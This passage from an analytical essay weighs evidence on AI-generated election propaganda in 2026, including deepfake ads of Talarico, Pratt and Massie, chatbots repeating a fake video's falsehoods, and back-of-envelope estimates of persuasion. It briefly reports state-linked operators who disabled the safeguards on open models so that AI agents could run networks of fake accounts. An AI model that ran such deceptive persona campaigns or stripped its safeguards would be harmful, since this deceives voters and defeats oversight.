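At that false-positive rate, the detector would have flagged about 10% of the candidates' images even if none were AI-made, yet it flagged only 6.1%. Either its false-positive rate was lower on the candidates' images, or some of the labels in the test were wrong. False positives could still account for much of the 6.1%, but the detector also missed about a third of the AI images in the test, so the true share could be higher or lower.

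The study measured what candidates posted, not how voters responded. Comparing the win rates of candidates who used more and less AI wouldn't show whether AI changed votes. Incumbents' campaigns scored about 20% lower than challengers' on the researchers' measure of AI use, and challengers usually lose to incumbents. Heavy users of AI would therefore lose more often even if AI had no effect on voters.

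#### Paxton's synthetic Talarico

In the Texas Senate race, Republican nominee Ken Paxton released a realistic ad in which an AI-generated version of Democrat James Talarico delivers some of his most controversial statements. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, the ad drew on real statements by Talarico about biological sex, God and Christianity, but changed some of the wording and removed some of the context.

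If the ad hurt Talarico, the remarks themselves may have caused most of the harm. To measure the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare the ad with one that showed the same words on screen. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to use the quotations alone, because the ad risked linking Paxton to the public backlash against AI. Nobody seems to have tested her view on Texans.

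Paxton's ad was also one of many. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Senate Republicans' campaign arm ran an ad in which Talarico appears to read his old social media posts aloud. In June 2026, the Trump-aligned group Citizens for Sanity announced a six-figure airtime purchase for an ad in which a synthetic Talarico, wearing a dress, sings about gender transitions for minors to the tune of "My Favorite Things". PolitiFact counted six ads by the group that mock him with AI-generated content. The fake video accusing him of misconduct, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as linked to Russia, appeared in October.

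In one of his response ads, Talarico walks through a warehouse full of televisions playing the Republican ads and denies their claims. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, reports that another of his ads carries the notice "Made by humans, not AI". Any change in Talarico's ratings would reflect all these ads and everything else in the campaign. Paxton could have measured his ad's effect by airing it only in randomly chosen media markets.

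#### Pratt's Batman videos

Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, ran for mayor of Los Angeles with openly artificial ads. The Washington Times describes one that casts him as a Batman-like hero saving the city from Mayor Karen Bass, who appears as a version of the Joker. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) notes that fans made many of the AI videos and that Pratt shared them, so their popularity came partly from the support he already had.

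The videos made Pratt better known, but perhaps mostly among people who couldn't vote for him. About 1% of Americans live in Los Angeles. If the 400,000 viewers in the invented example were spread evenly across the country, about 4,000 of them would live in the city, and the post would lastingly change ten minds instead of 250. Pratt's real audience was surely more local than that. FiftyPlusOne speculates that such videos mainly excite influencers who already like the candidate, which can bring in followers and donations from anywhere. The donations can then pay for ads aimed at Los Angeles voters.

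### The case for a limited danger

Some researchers and commentators expect AI propaganda to remain a small danger however good AI becomes, because people have limited attention and fixed loyalties. The low reach of most known influence operations supports this view, as do the field experiments on candidate choice and the study of Russian posts on Twitter in 2016. That study found no meaningful link between exposure to the posts and how people voted.

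The spending on AI ads also supports them. David Martin, co-founder of the advertising firm Adwave, told The Washington Times that producing a television spot used to cost $10,000 to $15,000 and can now cost as little as $50. But sponsors spent at least $80 million on the 164 AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by September, an average of nearly $490,000 each. At that level of spending, saving $15,000 pays for about 3% more airtime. The saving matters far more to a candidate for sheriff who previously couldn't afford television ads.

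Campaign professionals seem unsure that AI improves their ads. In a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, cited by FiftyPlusOne, 59% said they used AI at least weekly, but only 15% said generating creative content had been a valuable use of it. The Express Tribune (2026), however, reports that strategists and experts thought the midterm ads appeared effective. Strategists see private polling that researchers don't, but they have an interest in believing that their ads work.

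FiftyPlusOne warns that AI ads might backfire, but the consultants' experiment it cites shows only a penalty for carrying an AI notice. Rogelberg reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer, so that penalty would not have applied to most of them.

Party loyalty limits persuasion less in a primary, where every candidate belongs to the same party. Before Kentucky's Republican primary in May 2026, a group called MAGA KY ran an AI-generated ad showing Representative Thomas Massie holding hands with two left-wing Democrats, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, and checking into a hotel with them. The narrator called it a betrayal of President Trump, and a small disclaimer identified the ad as AI-generated. A Republican who would never vote for a Democrat could still turn against Massie.

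Television viewers are also closer to a captive audience than social media users are. Natalie Ebner and Didem Pehlivanoglu, who study ageing and deception at the University of Florida, told The Washington Times that older people may take the smoothness of AI video as a sign that it is real, and that repetition makes it seem more real. They were drawing on general research on ageing and did not test the Massie ad on voters.

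### The case for a greater danger

Other researchers and officials worry less about single posts than about chatbots, coordinated fake personas and a slow loss of trust. In the invented example, chatbots and fake personas could raise the share of people who pay attention or the size of the effect, but the example doesn't account for a loss of trust.

#### Chatbots that people already consult

Conversation has the best experimental evidence. If 10,000 voters each talked to a persuasive chatbot, with an effect of 10 points and 40% of it remaining a month later, the result would be

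10,000 × 0.10 × 0.4 = 400 lasting changes of mind,

more than the post achieved with a million views. The difficulty is getting 10,000 voters to talk to a propagandist's chatbot.

An operation could avoid that difficulty by influencing the assistants people already use. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users by the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. After the fake video about Talarico appeared, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated some of its falsehoods. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that chatbots can give an operation more credibility than any social media post. People who ask an assistant a question are also already paying attention. The Talarico case shows that a false story can get into chatbots' answers, but not how many Texans received such an answer or believed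 it.

Bengio and colleagues think AI's influence may grow as people become emotionally attached to chatbots and rely on them for advice. They cite research suggesting that longer and more personal interactions make an AI's content more persuasive. But they also think the risk could level off because of obstacles to persuasion in real life.

#### Coordinated fake personas

Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (September 2026) that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of AI agents, programs that can operate software on their own, to run influence campaigns. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts, with little human involvement. The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download, and in most cases the operators had turned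 off the safeguards.

This is good evidence that AI can now handle every stage of a campaign, but Frenkel and colleagues call the campaigns crude, and running more accounts doesn't by itself attract more readers. Operators can also lose a very large network all at once. X took down one with 200,000 accounts, which Jackson and Hendrix discuss with the Clemson researchers. The stronger worry is that agents could hold long, consistent conversations as members of a small community, or make a fringe opinion look common. The experiment with paraphrased posts only weakly supports the idea that they could make a fringe opinion look common.

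#### A slow loss of trust

Nate Persily, co-director of the Stanford Law AI Initiative, told Axios that the main harm is that bad actors can dismiss real evidence as another deepfake, rather than that AI will fool people. Some experimental evidence supports this concern. Viewers were less likely to hold a genuine recording of a confession against the speaker when researchers had wrongly labelled it as a deepfake. However, the speaker was a fictional official and the warning came from the researchers. Voters may be less willing to believe a politician's own denial.

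Persily also expects people who see more artificial media to care less about what is true. Kreps thinks constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise. NPR's review of 2024 similarly describes how people faced with a polluted information environment "just started to give up".

Polls show that many Americans worry about AI-generated content. In a March 2026 Marist survey cited by FiftyPlusOne, 85% expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. More than half told Pew in September 2025 that they weren't confident they could detect AI-generated content, according to Capital News Service. But news coverage can make people worry about AI even if they haven't seen any AI propaganda, and people who worry may still trust elections.

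Americans' trust in politicians and institutions has been falling for other reasons too, so AI's share of the decline is hard to separate. Suppose AI lowers trust in elections by half a point a year. Two surveys of 1,000 people each can easily differ by chance by up to

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 4.4 points.

Researchers comparing two surveys would need about nine years to see a decline of that size clearly, and would still have to show that AI caused it.
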